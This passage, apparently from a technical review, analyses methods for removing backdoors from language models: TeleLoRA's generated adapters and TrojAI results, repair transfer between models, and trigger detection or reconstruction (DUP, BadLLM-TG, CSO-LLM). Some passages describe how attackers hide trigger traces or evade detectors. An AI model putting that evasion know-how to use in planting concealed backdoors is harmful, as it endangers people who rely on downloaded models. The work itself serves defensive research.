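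Averages alone give the generator little information about which neurons are active together, and a backdoor's direction may be spread over many neurons. Lin and colleagues therefore add products such as XXᵀX. The table XXᵀ measures how similar each pair of reference texts is at this layer, and multiplying by X again mixes the texts' activations according to that similarity. Repeating the operation strengthens the directions that dominate the activations. In the TrojAI experiment, the generator had 12 stacked layers with a hidden size of 16.

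Reese and colleagues report that the generator has 30,000 learnable parameters. The code in Lin and colleagues' appendix gives roughly 40,000 with these settings, if every internal size is 16, so the reported figure probably refers to the generator for one type of layer. Either count is much smaller than the 163,840 numbers the generator produces for a rank-20 adapter on a layer of width 4,096. The small size matters because there were only eight training cases, each an entire language model, and a generator with many millions of parameters could memorise an adapter for each.

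The symmetry guarantees that the generator will run on a model of a new width, but the adapter it produces may still be useless. Reese and colleagues report that a generator trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it more resistant to jailbreaks, although both differ from the Llama-3.1 model in width and number of layers. They give no success rates.

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to handle the mismatch in widths. It learns a mapping between two models' activations and uses it to transfer an intervention, such as one that removes a backdoor, from one model to the other. This method requires learning a mapping for each new model, whereas a trained TeleLoRA generator needs no further training.

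### Training the generator

TeleLoRA has one generator for each type of linear layer, of which a Llama model has seven. For example, all the query projections in all the models share one generator, and all the key projections share another. A model with more layers uses the same generators more often, so depth is no more of an obstacle than width. Sharing also lets the computer process one layer at a time, which Lin and colleagues say cuts memory use by a factor of 25 to 100.

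The training data are repair examples for each model in the training set, and the loss L is the usual one, which measures how far the model's answer is from the clean answer. In ordinary LoRA training, the gradient of L changes the adapter directly. Here it has to change the generator's parameters θ, and the chain rule splits the calculation in two:

∂L/∂θ = Σ over layers of ∂L/∂(U, V) × ∂(U, V)/∂θ

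Computing the first factor takes the language model, and computing the second takes only the generator. The two never have to be in full use at the same time, so Lin and colleagues divide each training iteration into three phases:

1. Pick one of the models at random, load it onto the graphics processor and run the generators to fill in its adapters.
2. Run the model with those adapters on repair examples, forwards and then backwards, to find how the loss depends on each U and V.
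3. Run each generator again, forwards and then backwards, to turn those results into changes to θ.

Running the generators a second time avoids storing all their intermediate results while the language model is using the memory. This technique, called gradient checkpointing, uses more computation to save memory. Peak memory use is then about the same as in ordinary LoRA training on the largest model in the set. Lin and colleagues could train on models of up to 8 billion parameters with a single processor and 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, leaving only 8 for the rest of the training process.

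### Forward passes on the new model

Ordinary LoRA training runs each example forwards through the model, compares its output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change the adapter. The backward pass uses a lot of memory because it needs intermediate results from every layer. Reese and colleagues point out that TeleLoRA needs only forward passes on the new model, using clean sentences. It also needs no correct answers.

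The simplest version generates all the adapters at once from the unrepaired model's activations. Once the defender attaches them, each layer's adapter changes the inputs to later layers, so the later adapters no longer fit the inputs they receive. Lin and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which the defender updates the adapter weights with a step size of 0.1, records the activations again with the partial adapter in place, and repeats this for 3 to 10 steps. They found that the gradual version often improved the adapter on unseen models. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that it reduces the mismatch between the adapters and their inputs.

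Ten steps with 50 reference texts take 500 forward passes. By comparison, training a model-agnostic adapter once on each of the 8,000 repair examples in Lin and colleagues' TrojAI pool takes 8,000 forward passes and 8,000 backward passes, which the defender has to repeat for every new model. The defender also has to train the generator, but only once and in advance, which was convenient under TrojAI's one-hour limit.

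### What ordinary text can reveal about a trigger

The generator receives only the new model's activations on harmless text, which does not contain the trigger. The resulting adapter could still suppress the backdoor in two ways. The clean activations might contain traces of the trigger or the planted behaviour that the generator has learned to detect. Or the generator might have learned a general way to make any model less sensitive to odd phrases in a prompt, and might use the activations only to fit it to the new model's neurons. Lin and colleagues report no test that distinguishes between these explanations.

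If the method depends on traces, an attacker can defeat it by training the model to leave none. If it works by general suppression, it may fail on triggers very different from those in its training data, such as a formal tone or the language of the request.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as instilling false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between each model's activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of random web text. A language-model agent given readings of these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even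 with ten times as many questions.

None of those 33 models had a trigger, though, and the traces were easy to obscure. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose. Backdoored models are often trained on a similar mixture because the attacker wants them to behave normally most of the time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on models with real triggers and found that activations or output probabilities on clean text could reveal words connected with the planted behaviour. But when they penalised the model during fine-tuning for giving those words extra probability on clean inputs, the words fell far down the rankings, while the backdoor remained detectable in the weights. An attacker can therefore remove a trace on clean text. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about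 800 backdoored models, contains vaguer traces. Some of its models score very differently on tests of truthfulness, and poisoning left models broadly easier to jailbreak. These signs might show that someone has tampered with a model without showing what the trigger is.

The successful comparisons above subtract the original model, but TeleLoRA's generator has no original to subtract. This is a serious limitation because fine-tuning changes a model very little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that, in the small models it examined, a clean fine-tune's changes amounted to about 0.1% of the size of the original weights. A generator with 30,000 parameters can't store a copy of the original activations for comparison. Permutation symmetry makes the comparison harder still, because neurons can be identified only by their behavior on the reference texts.

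The generator for a layer also gets no information about how the attacker changed that layer's W or anything after it, because the layer's input on a fixed text depends only on the layers before it. Khilar's method examines those changes directly, and its top-ranked candidate was a piece of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, it needs the original model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it. Even after Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

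Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, provide more direct evidence against traces of a backdoor in activations on harmless prompts. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 such prompts. If those activations had contained enough information about the backdoor, the copy might have acquired it too. Instead, the two models stayed close on harmless prompts and diverged sharply on triggered ones. For a backdoor that made the model quote Voldemort, the gap on triggered prompts was about 40 standard deviations above the harmless average. A TeleLoRA generator would receive almost the same table X from the backdoored model as from its clean copy, and so produce almost the same adapter for both.

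The match was not perfect, so a faint trace could remain in what the copy failed to reproduce. The gap was also about 3 standard deviations for prompts that were only close to the trigger. Reference text on a subject close to the trigger might therefore reveal something, but a defender who has 50 texts and doesn't know the trigger would include such text only by luck.

Khilar summarises theoretical work which proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of those weights. Clean activations can't reveal such a backdoor either, because anyone who has the weights can compute them. The proofs don't cover backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data, which is how NIST made the TrojAI models.

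TeleLoRA's training set is probably the strongest reason to doubt that it reads traces. Of the eight models in the TrojAI experiment, only the practice Llama had a planted backdoor. Lin and colleagues paired the other seven, which were clean, with jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. A clean model's activations can't reveal which jailbreaks the researchers assigned to it. To learn how traces correspond to triggers, the generator would need many backdoored models with different triggers. General suppression is therefore the more likely explanation for whatever it achieved on the hidden models.

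Reese and colleagues report that TeleLoRA transferred jailbreak resistance between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its TrojAI version much better than copying the LoRA weights did. This suggests that generating a new adapter is worthwhile. But jailbreaks also work on clean models, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the generator can detect a planted trigger.

A more informative experiment would be easy to run because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is public. A researcher could generate one adapter from its clean activations and another from those of a backdoored fine-tune, then attach each in turn to the backdoored model. If both adapters lowered the ASR equally, traces of the backdoor would have contributed nothing. If the second worked clearly better, the researcher could repeat the test on a model trained to leave no trace on clean text, to see whether the advantage disappeared.

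## TeleLoRA against model-specific and model-agnostic LoRA

Lin and colleagues tested TeleLoRA in two experiments. The first compared it with a model-agnostic LoRA adapter on the hidden TrojAI models. The second compared it with ordinary model-specific and model-agnostic adapters, but on jailbreaks instead of planted backdoors. Neither experiment shows how the two kinds of ordinary adapter compare at removing a backdoor, although the paper's argument starts from the difference between them.

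### The Trojan experiment

For the TrojAI experiment, Lin and colleagues wrote 1,000 repair examples for each of the eight training models, starting from questions in SQuAD v2, a public reading-comprehension dataset. They added the known trigger to the practice Llama's questions and a random jailbreak prompt to each of the other models' questions, so the pool contained only one planted trigger.

The LoRA baseline fine-tuned each hidden model on all 8,000 examples, while TeleLoRA's generator learned from the same examples on the eight training models. This difference may have helped TeleLoRA. The Llama among the training models misbehaves when its own trigger is in the prompt, so the generator had a real backdoor to correct in about an eighth of its training. That Llama's 1,000 examples gave the LoRA baseline little misbehaviour to correct, just as P's examples would on model Q.

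Lin and colleagues report a Fidelity of 0.51 for TeleLoRA, 0.45 for LoRA and 0.52 for Perspecta, another team in the programme. Leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The table below compares their LoRA baseline with the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce. The leaderboard's TrinitySRITrojAI entry has the same figures as TeleLoRA. The last column and LoRA's attack success rate (ASR) are estimates, explained later.

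| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU, poisoned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity | Fidelity, poisoned models only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.18 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI (TeleLoRA) | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| trojai-example | 0.761 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.455 | 0.05 |
| Another TrinitySRITrojAI team | 0.773 | 0.590 | 0.588 | 0.447 | 0.03 |
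| Perspecta-IUB | 0.755 | 0.555 | 0.553 | 0.418 | 0.03 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.298 | 0.20 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.583 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.09 |
| LoRA baseline (not on the leaderboard) | 0.70–0.75 (estimate) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

NIST's *Results*, a guide to the programme's leaderboards, describes a main table that lists only each team's best submission, which would explain why SRI's weaker LoRA run is missing.

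Lin and colleagues call TeleLoRA's ASR on the poisoned models "best-in-class", but two other entries had a lower ASR. Out of 1,200 triggered prompts, the models showed the planted behaviour on 703 after TeleLoRA's repair, compared with 699 for PL-GIFT and 486 for TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU. Those two entries also reduced the models' MMLU scores to the level of guessing, so the claim holds if it covers only entries that left the models usable. Even so, the backdoors still worked on 59% of triggered prompts after TeleLoRA's repair.

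TeleLoRA seems to have generated its adapters quickly. Its run over all 21 models took 17,413 seconds, less than a minute more per model than the run for trojai-example, which took 16,237 seconds and appears to repair very little. PL-GIFT's run took 68,276 seconds.

### Fidelity on the poisoned models alone

We have to exclude the nine clean models to see how well each method suppressed backdoors, because clean models get Fidelity credit just for keeping their MMLU scores.

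The leaderboard doesn't give the models' MMLU scores before repair, but trojai-example's scores are a reasonable stand-in. By that estimate, TeleLoRA's clean models kept 0.510/0.590 = 0.864 of their MMLU. Total Fidelity across all 21 models is 21 × 0.507 = 10.65, and the 9 clean models account for 9 × 0.864 = 7.78 of it. That leaves 2.87 for the 12 poisoned models, an average of 0.24 each. The same calculation gives 0.18 for Perspecta and 0.08 for LoRA, though LoRA's published figures are rounded, so its value could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.09.

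The calculation assumes that the leaderboard's Fidelity is a plain mean over the 21 models, that trojai-example left MMLU unchanged, and that the ratio of the averages is close to the average of each model's ratio. The second assumption matters little, because if the models started at 0.60, each of the three estimates would rise by about 0.01 and their order would stay the same.

The ASR column provides a check. TeleLoRA's poisoned models kept 0.90 of their MMLU, so an estimate of 0.24 implies a relative fall in ASR of 0.24/0.90, or 27%. To end at 0.586 after that fall, their ASR must have started at about 0.80. The same calculation for all seven leaderboard entries gives starting values between 0.76 and 0.81, reasonably close to the 0.75 that NIST's three planted strengths would average. For LoRA, an 8% fall from that range gives an ASR of 0.70 to 0.75 after repair.

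TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU's score of 0.20, which beats Perspecta's, looks wrong because its models could only guess. The score is this high because a model that guesses still keeps 0.42 of its MMLU score. Counting only the part of MMLU above 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing, corrects this and gives about 0.22 for TeleLoRA, 0.17 for Perspecta, 0.07 for LoRA and nearly zero for TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU.

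TeleLoRA was therefore the best of these methods on poisoned models, but its results on clean models put it behind Perspecta overall. It cut the clean models' MMLU from about 0.59 to 0.51, which is nearly a quarter of their margin over random guessing. Lin and colleagues describe the loss as small, but a defender who repairs every suspect model would cause this loss whenever the model was actually clean. If 14 of the 21 models had been poisoned instead of 12, and each method had kept its average performance on each kind of model, TeleLoRA would have narrowly beaten Perspecta.

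### A better method or a stronger dose

Even the gap between 0.24 and 0.08 doesn't establish that generating an adapter works better than training one on the same pool, because TeleLoRA may have changed the models more. It lowered their MMLU scores by 10% to 14%, while LoRA lowered them by about 5%. A LoRA run with more steps or a higher learning rate might have lowered both ASR and MMLU further. Lin and colleagues report one result for each method, so the two can't be compared at an equal loss of ability. They give TeleLoRA's rank and size but not LoRA's rank, learning rate or number of steps.

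The averages also don't show how the improvement varied across the 12 poisoned models. A relative fall of 27% could mean that TeleLoRA weakened every backdoor by about a quarter, or that it removed three and barely affected the rest. Uniform weakening would fit the idea that the generator learned a general way to suppress odd phrases. If only three backdoors disappeared, it would be worth checking whether their triggers resembled the practice Llama's phrase.

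### The jailbreak experiment

The second experiment used eight public models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. Lin and colleagues assigned five jailbreak prompts to each model, with 100 repair examples per jailbreak. They trained each model-specific adapter on its own model's 500 examples, and each model-agnostic adapter on all 4,000. They trained TeleLoRA's generator on all eight models, each with its own 500 examples. They then tested the adapters on all 40 jailbreaks, using examples not in the training data.

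They measured success by perplexity, which shows how improbable a given text is according to a model. If the text has T tokens and the model gives token t the probability pₜ after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log pₜ )

A perplexity of 11 means the model gave the tokens of the reference answer a geometric mean probability of 1 in 11, and a lower perplexity is better.

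| Adapter | Jailbreaks in the training data | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific LoRA | 5 | 11.31 |
| Model-agnostic LoRA | 40 | 11.86 |
| TeleLoRA | 5 for each model, 40 for the generator | 10.96 |

TeleLoRA gave the reference tokens about 3% more probability than model-specific LoRA did, and about 8% more than model-agnostic LoRA. All eight test models had been in the generator's training set, so this is evidence that TeleLoRA can apply what it learns from some of its training models to others, but it doesn't show how well TeleLoRA works on new models.

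Surprisingly, the adapter trained on all 40 jailbreaks did worse than the model-specific adapter, which was trained on only five. Training on five may also help against the other 35, because many jailbreaks are long instructions to play a character who has no rules, and a model that learns to ignore a few of them may ignore the rest. That would explain why the model-specific adapter did well, but not why adding the other 35 to the training made the results worse.

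Lin and colleagues say only that the pooled examples "may not match the current LLM". This could hurt, for example, if each model's examples carried answers in that model's own style, because seven-eighths of the pool would then teach a model to write like the other models. Suppose a model would begin an answer with "The" 80% of the time, but only the eighth of the pool that came from this model begins that way. An adapter that learned the pool's proportions would give "The" a probability of 0.125, which adds log(0.8/0.125) = 1.86 to the loss at that token. The two adapters' losses differ by only log(11.86/11.31) = 0.048 per token, so one such token in every 39 would account for the whole gap.

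This explanation may be wrong, because a perplexity of 11 is high for text in a model's own words. The test answers may have come from other models too, in which case a mixture of styles should have helped. The training budget could also explain the gap. With the same number of steps, an adapter would see each example in a pool of 4,000 only an eighth as often as in a set of 500. And if the figures are plain averages over eight models, a perplexity 4.4 higher on just one of them would produce the full difference of 0.55. Without the results for each model, it's hard to choose between these explanations, and the experiment is weak evidence that pooling examples is itself harmful.

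### Why perplexity is not attack success

A safe answer in unexpected words gets a poor perplexity even though the attack has failed. The opposite error is more worrying: a response can get a good perplexity even though the attack has succeeded, because perplexity averages over every token and the first one or two can decide whether a model follows a jailbreak.

Suppose the first token of a 50-token clean answer determines whether the attack fails, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the probabilities of the other 49 tokens stay the same. The attack then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 10%, but the average log loss rises by only log(9)/50 = 0.044, which would raise a perplexity of 10.96 to 11.45. The perplexity gap between TeleLoRA and model-agnostic LoRA is larger than this, so it could reflect a large change in ASR or only a change in style.

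The questions may also matter. In the TrojAI experiment, Lin and colleagues attached the jailbreaks to harmless SQuAD questions and used normal answers as the target. If they built the second experiment's examples the same way, it measured whether a model still answers a factual question properly when the prompt contains a jailbreak. But people usually attach jailbreaks to requests that the model should refuse.

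### Comparisons still to be made

Lin and colleagues could not train model-specific adapters for the hidden TrojAI models because the triggers were secret, but they had 1,000 repair examples for the practice Llama's trigger. They could have trained one adapter on those examples and another on all 8,000, then compared the ASR of the two resulting models, but they report no such comparison.

The TeleLoRA paper also didn't test Trojan removal on an unfamiliar architecture. The hidden models had the same two architectures as NIST's practice models, and the generator had trained on versions of both, so the paper's "unseen" models were new fine-tunes of familiar models. This is still a useful test, since attackers can easily fine-tune a popular model and upload the result. But the generator's ability to run on any width, a large part of its design, didn't contribute to the Trojan scores.

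NIST has made the hidden models and test prompts public, in a record first issued in August 2025, so both experiments are now possible. A researcher could train a model-specific adapter for each poisoned model on half of its triggered prompts, paired with answers from the public original model, and measure ASR on the other half. Adding the other 11 models' examples to the training data would give a model-agnostic adapter for comparison. To test TeleLoRA on a new architecture, the researcher could leave every Gemma model out of the generator's training, then use the generator to repair the hidden Gemma models.

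There appears to be no published replication of TeleLoRA. (Anyone searching for one should know that the ICLR 2025 conference lists Lin and colleagues' paper under a slightly different title, *Teleporting Alignment across Large Language Models for Trojan Mitigation*.)

### Moving a finished repair to another model

Copying an adapter transferred jailbreak resistance to the TrojAI Llama much less well than TeleLoRA did, but Reese and colleagues do not quantify the difference. This result is a little surprising because fine-tuning usually leaves the neurons in the same order and changes the weights only slightly, so an adapter made for the original model should fit the fine-tuned version fairly well.

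A defender who wants to move an adapter between models of different shapes has to translate it first. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) translate the weights with Cross-LoRA, which aligns subspaces of the two models and needs no further training data. In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) translate activations instead. They record both models' activations on a small set of prompts, fit linear converters between corresponding layers, and use the converters to apply the first model's adapter to the second.

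*PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, uses similar arithmetic to carry a direction from a small model to a larger relative. The researchers run the same harmless texts through both models and fit a matrix M and a vector c so that

A_large(x) ≈ M A_small(x) + c

where A is a model's activations on text x at a chosen layer. If a direction d is the difference between two activations in the small model, then c cancels and the matching direction in the large model is Md.

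Relying on harmless texts is a weakness for backdoor removal. *PRISM* fits the map M on the principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most. A direction that only a rare trigger activates would vary little on harmless text, so the procedure might discard it before fitting M. Including triggered prompts would help, but the defender would have to know the trigger.

Oozeer and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on backdoors, with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A direction that counteracted a planted behaviour in one model also reduced it in another after being mapped to that model. This is more direct evidence of backdoor removal across different models than TeleLoRA's, because TeleLoRA's TrojAI test involved no new architecture.

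However, the two models in each of their transfers had the same backdoor, and the researchers knew the trigger. In the earlier example, this would be like knowing that "copper lantern" makes both P and Q advertise. A defender could then work out the repair once, in the smaller model, and reuse it. If the defender had mapped the practice Llama's repair into a hidden TrojAI model with a different trigger, it would mostly have cancelled the practice Llama's trigger rather than the hidden model's.

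### Later work on generated repairs

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA research, notes that generated adapters typically do worse than directly trained ones. TeleLoRA's lead over LoRA on the TrojAI models is a weak counterexample, because direct training usually has examples of the task it will be tested on, and the LoRA baseline had no examples for the hidden triggers.

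Generated adapters can match direct training if the generator's input describes what the adapter should do. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained generators that turn written safety policies into LoRA weights, with a separate generator for each of two reasoning models. On the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the generated adapter raised the share of safe responses from 80.0% to 97.6%, compared with 97.0% for direct training. A safety policy describes the behavior to prevent, such as privacy violations, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor has no such description to supply.

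*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later relative of TeleLoRA, though it addresses a different problem, which is that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Its generator takes a model's average activations on 50 prompts and produces a small side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size. The side network uses the model's activations on each new prompt to route harmful prompts to a refusal. Safe prompts get the model's ordinary answer, and the model's weights don't change.

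Aliev and colleagues trained each generator on 18 fine-tuned versions of one base model and tested it on four others. They repeated this with three different sets of four, on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. With the generated networks, the rate fell below 1% on every new version, and task accuracy stayed within one percentage point on average.

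These results are far stronger than TeleLoRA's, but the problem is easier because a request for help with a crime is recognisable from its content, whichever model receives it. A backdoor trigger can be any harmless phrase, so there is no reason to expect a side network trained on harmful prompts to stop it.

It is also unclear how much the generator's access to each model's activations contributed. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for models fine-tuned with LoRA, then attached them unchanged to fully fine-tuned versions of the same models. Harmful responses on those versions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, as good a result as on the LoRA models. When they recorded the activations with less suitable prompts, accuracy dropped by about two points on the harder tasks, but the protection against harmful prompts remained. Much of that protection probably came from features that harmful prompts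 share across versions of one base model. Backdoors with unrelated triggers have much less in common for a generator to learn.

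## Training an adapter on a model's own detected triggers

A model-specific adapter is trained on data that contain the trigger it has to suppress, so it doesn't depend on what different backdoors have in common. Those data are hard to get, but a defender can pick out triggered inputs as they arrive or try to reconstruct the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, picks out triggered inputs using a method called Detection-guided Unlearning for Purification. (This is a different Hu from the one who introduced LoRA.) The method assumes that a user has downloaded a text classifier from an untrusted source and has some clean, labelled examples, but not the classifier's training data.

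### How DUP finds triggered inputs

DUP compares the activations that each incoming text produces with those that clean texts produce:

1. It scores each layer by how well the layer separates the classes of the clean examples. The score is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, and DUP keeps the three best layers.
2. At each of these layers it measures how far the text's activations f(x) lie from the clean average c, using the Mahalanobis distance √((f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c)), where Σ records how clean activations vary. It then averages the three distances.
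3. It lists the changes in activations from each layer to the next and calculates how much of the total change lies along a single direction.
4. It standardises both measures and adds them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It flags the text if the sum exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean validation texts would exceed.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's activations lie from the clean average, relative to how much clean activations vary in that direction. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A text whose activations lie 2 units from the average has a distance of 1 if the deviation is along the first direction and 4 if it is along the second.

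The third step looks for a trigger that consistently shifts the activations in the same direction. Its score is s₁/(s₁ + s₂ + …), where s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of the table of changes, largest first. The score is 1 if every change lies along one line and 0.1 if the changes spread equally over ten directions. Hu, Ding and colleagues report results with and without this measure as AUC, the chance that a random triggered text scores higher than a random clean one. Including the measure changed the AUC by at most 1.3 points in 11 of 12 tests and raised it from 85.7% to 99.3% in the other.

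### Unlearning without a correct answer

DUP then makes a copy of the model and attaches a rank-32 LoRA adapter to it. The original serves as a fixed "teacher" and the copy as a "student", of which only the adapter is trainable. The loss has two terms:

L = −λ₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher) on flagged texts + λ₂ · cross-entropy(student, true label) on clean texts

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. Because of the minus sign, training increases this difference on flagged texts. The second term keeps the student accurate on ordinary texts. When Hu, Ding and colleagues removed the second term, attack success fell to zero but the classifier became unusable. When they removed the first term instead, accuracy stayed high but the backdoor remained largely intact.

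The flagged texts have no clean answers, unlike ordinary repair examples, so the student only learns to disagree with the teacher. Suppose the trigger makes the teacher 99% sure that a negative film review is positive. The divergence is 0 if the student gives the same probabilities, 1.61 if it gives each label 50%, and 4.50 if it is 99% sure the review is negative. When there are only two labels, the one that disagrees with the attacker's answer is the correct one.

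This works less well with more labels. If a trigger makes a classifier label a business article "World", the divergence is largest when the student is certain of whichever topic the teacher rated least likely, which could be "Sports". The ASR would then be zero, but the answer would still be wrong. A model that writes free text has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and the first term does not favour sensible ones.

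### Results on film reviews

Hu, Ding and colleagues tested the detector on three datasets, but they report repair results only for SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels. They used four models: BERT, BART, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B. The four attacks used a rare word (BadNets), the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" (AddSent), a biblical style (Stylebkd) and a particular sentence structure (Synbkd). These are the results for the two larger models, in per cent:

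| Model and attack | Triggered texts missed | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BadNets | 32.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama, AddSent | 1.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Llama, Stylebkd | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 90.6 |
| Llama, Synbkd | 24.1 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen, BadNets | 0.4 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen, AddSent | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 83.5 |
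| Qwen, Stylebkd | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen, Synbkd | 13.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 84.0 |

Across all 16 combinations of model and attack, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. In every case, DUP had the lowest ASR of the methods compared. On Llama, ONION, which deletes words that make a text improbable, left an ASR of 23% to 99.9%. TextGuard, which uses an ensemble of models, left an ASR of 18% to 97%, though it kept more accuracy than DUP on three of the four attacks.

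Some of DUP's results look too good. After Qwen was repaired against AddSent, it never mistakenly gave a triggered review the attacker's label, although it got one in six ordinary reviews wrong. Even the clean model in Arora and colleagues' experiment mislabelled some triggered reviews this way. The trigger may now push the repaired model towards "negative", or the whole model may have shifted that way. A loss that rewards disagreement would produce either effect. Adding the trigger to positive reviews would reveal such a bias, but the published ASR covers only triggered texts that should not get the attacker's label.

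### When the detector is wrong

On film reviews the detector missed 10.0% of triggered texts on average and flagged 6.7% of clean ones. (The paper's appendix gives the definitions of these two error rates the wrong way round, as the rule for setting the threshold shows.) The effect of these errors depends on how common triggers are. The figures below apply the two averages to 1,000 incoming texts:

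| Triggered texts | Caught | Missed | Clean texts flagged | Triggered share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 54 | 77% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 64 | 41% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 67 | 12% |

If triggers are rare, the unlearning term mostly trains the student to abandon correct answers. The second term then has to restore those answers using clean texts that may not resemble the flagged ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will use the trigger rarely, so the last row is probably closer to real traffic than the first.

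False alarms alone don't explain why Qwen lost so much accuracy. The detector flagged 5.7% to 7.4% of clean texts on Qwen and 6.2% to 8.5% on Llama, yet accuracy fell by an average of 8.3 points on Qwen and 3.2 points on Llama.

Missed triggers seem to do less harm. The detector missed 32% of the rare-word texts on Llama and 44% of the Synbkd texts on BERT, but the repairs still cut ASR to 1.4% and 5.5%. The texts it caught contained the same trigger as the ones it missed, so the adapter could generalise to the missed texts. This would not apply to a second trigger that the detector never caught.

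DUP's algorithm puts triggered texts that the detector misses in the clean set, where the second loss term trains the student on their labels. If those labels are correct, a missed text becomes an ordinary repair example. But a user who labels incoming texts with the downloaded model's predictions would train the student to keep the backdoor.

Hu, Ding and colleagues did not test the unlearning step with a perfect detector or a random one, so it is hard to tell how much detection contributes. They did test an attacker who trains the backdoored model to make its activations on triggered inputs resemble those on clean inputs. On BERT, this raised the attack success rate after repair from 5.8% to 12.3% for the biblical-style trigger, and from 5.5% to 8.4% for the sentence-structure trigger. The rate stayed below 4% for the two simpler triggers.

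### Reconstructing the trigger from poisoned data

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to as many clean prompts as the repair needs. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to work out the trigger of a BERT classifier. The method trains a classifier on the poisoned training set and estimates the attacker's label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most during early training. Llama then searches the texts with that label for odd patterns, inserts a candidate pattern into other texts and receives the classifier's losses as feedback. In one example, it picked out the letters "cf", tried a version without them, and found that adding them flipped the classifier's answer. The exchange took 3,607 tokens.

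Without the feedback, the attack success rate after repair on a hate-speech dataset was 8 to 71 percentage points higher, depending on the attack.

BadLLM-TG retrains the BERT model itself, rather than an adapter, on the original data and a copy containing the reconstructed trigger. The abstract reports an average reduction in attack success rate of 76.2%, but the results table shows a fall from 93.3% to 14.3%, which is 79 percentage points or a relative reduction of 85%. Average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, with one large drop, from 90.6% to 70.3%, on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger.

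The attacker poisoned 20% of the training set in the main experiment and between 10% and 40% in the others, so Llama had plenty of examples to learn from. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge training set would be much harder to find this way.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Most people who download a model don't get its training data. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger using only the model and 50 clean examples. There are over 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, so it builds candidates one token at a time and keeps the best 20 at each step.

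The obvious search looks for words that make the classifier choose a given label, but many ordinary words do that. "Magnificent" makes a review look positive without any backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore score a candidate z for a label t as

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where a lower score is better. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of t, so it is low when z flips the answer. C measures whether z moves the model's activations towards those of genuine examples of t. A planted trigger should change the answer without making the text resemble a positive review.

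In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "Effective" had M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, while "seriously" had M = 0.798 and C = 0.100. With λ = 50, their scores were 16.6 and 5.8, respectively. "Effective" dropped from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to second. The full search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens across 20 poisoned versions of Qwen3-4B.

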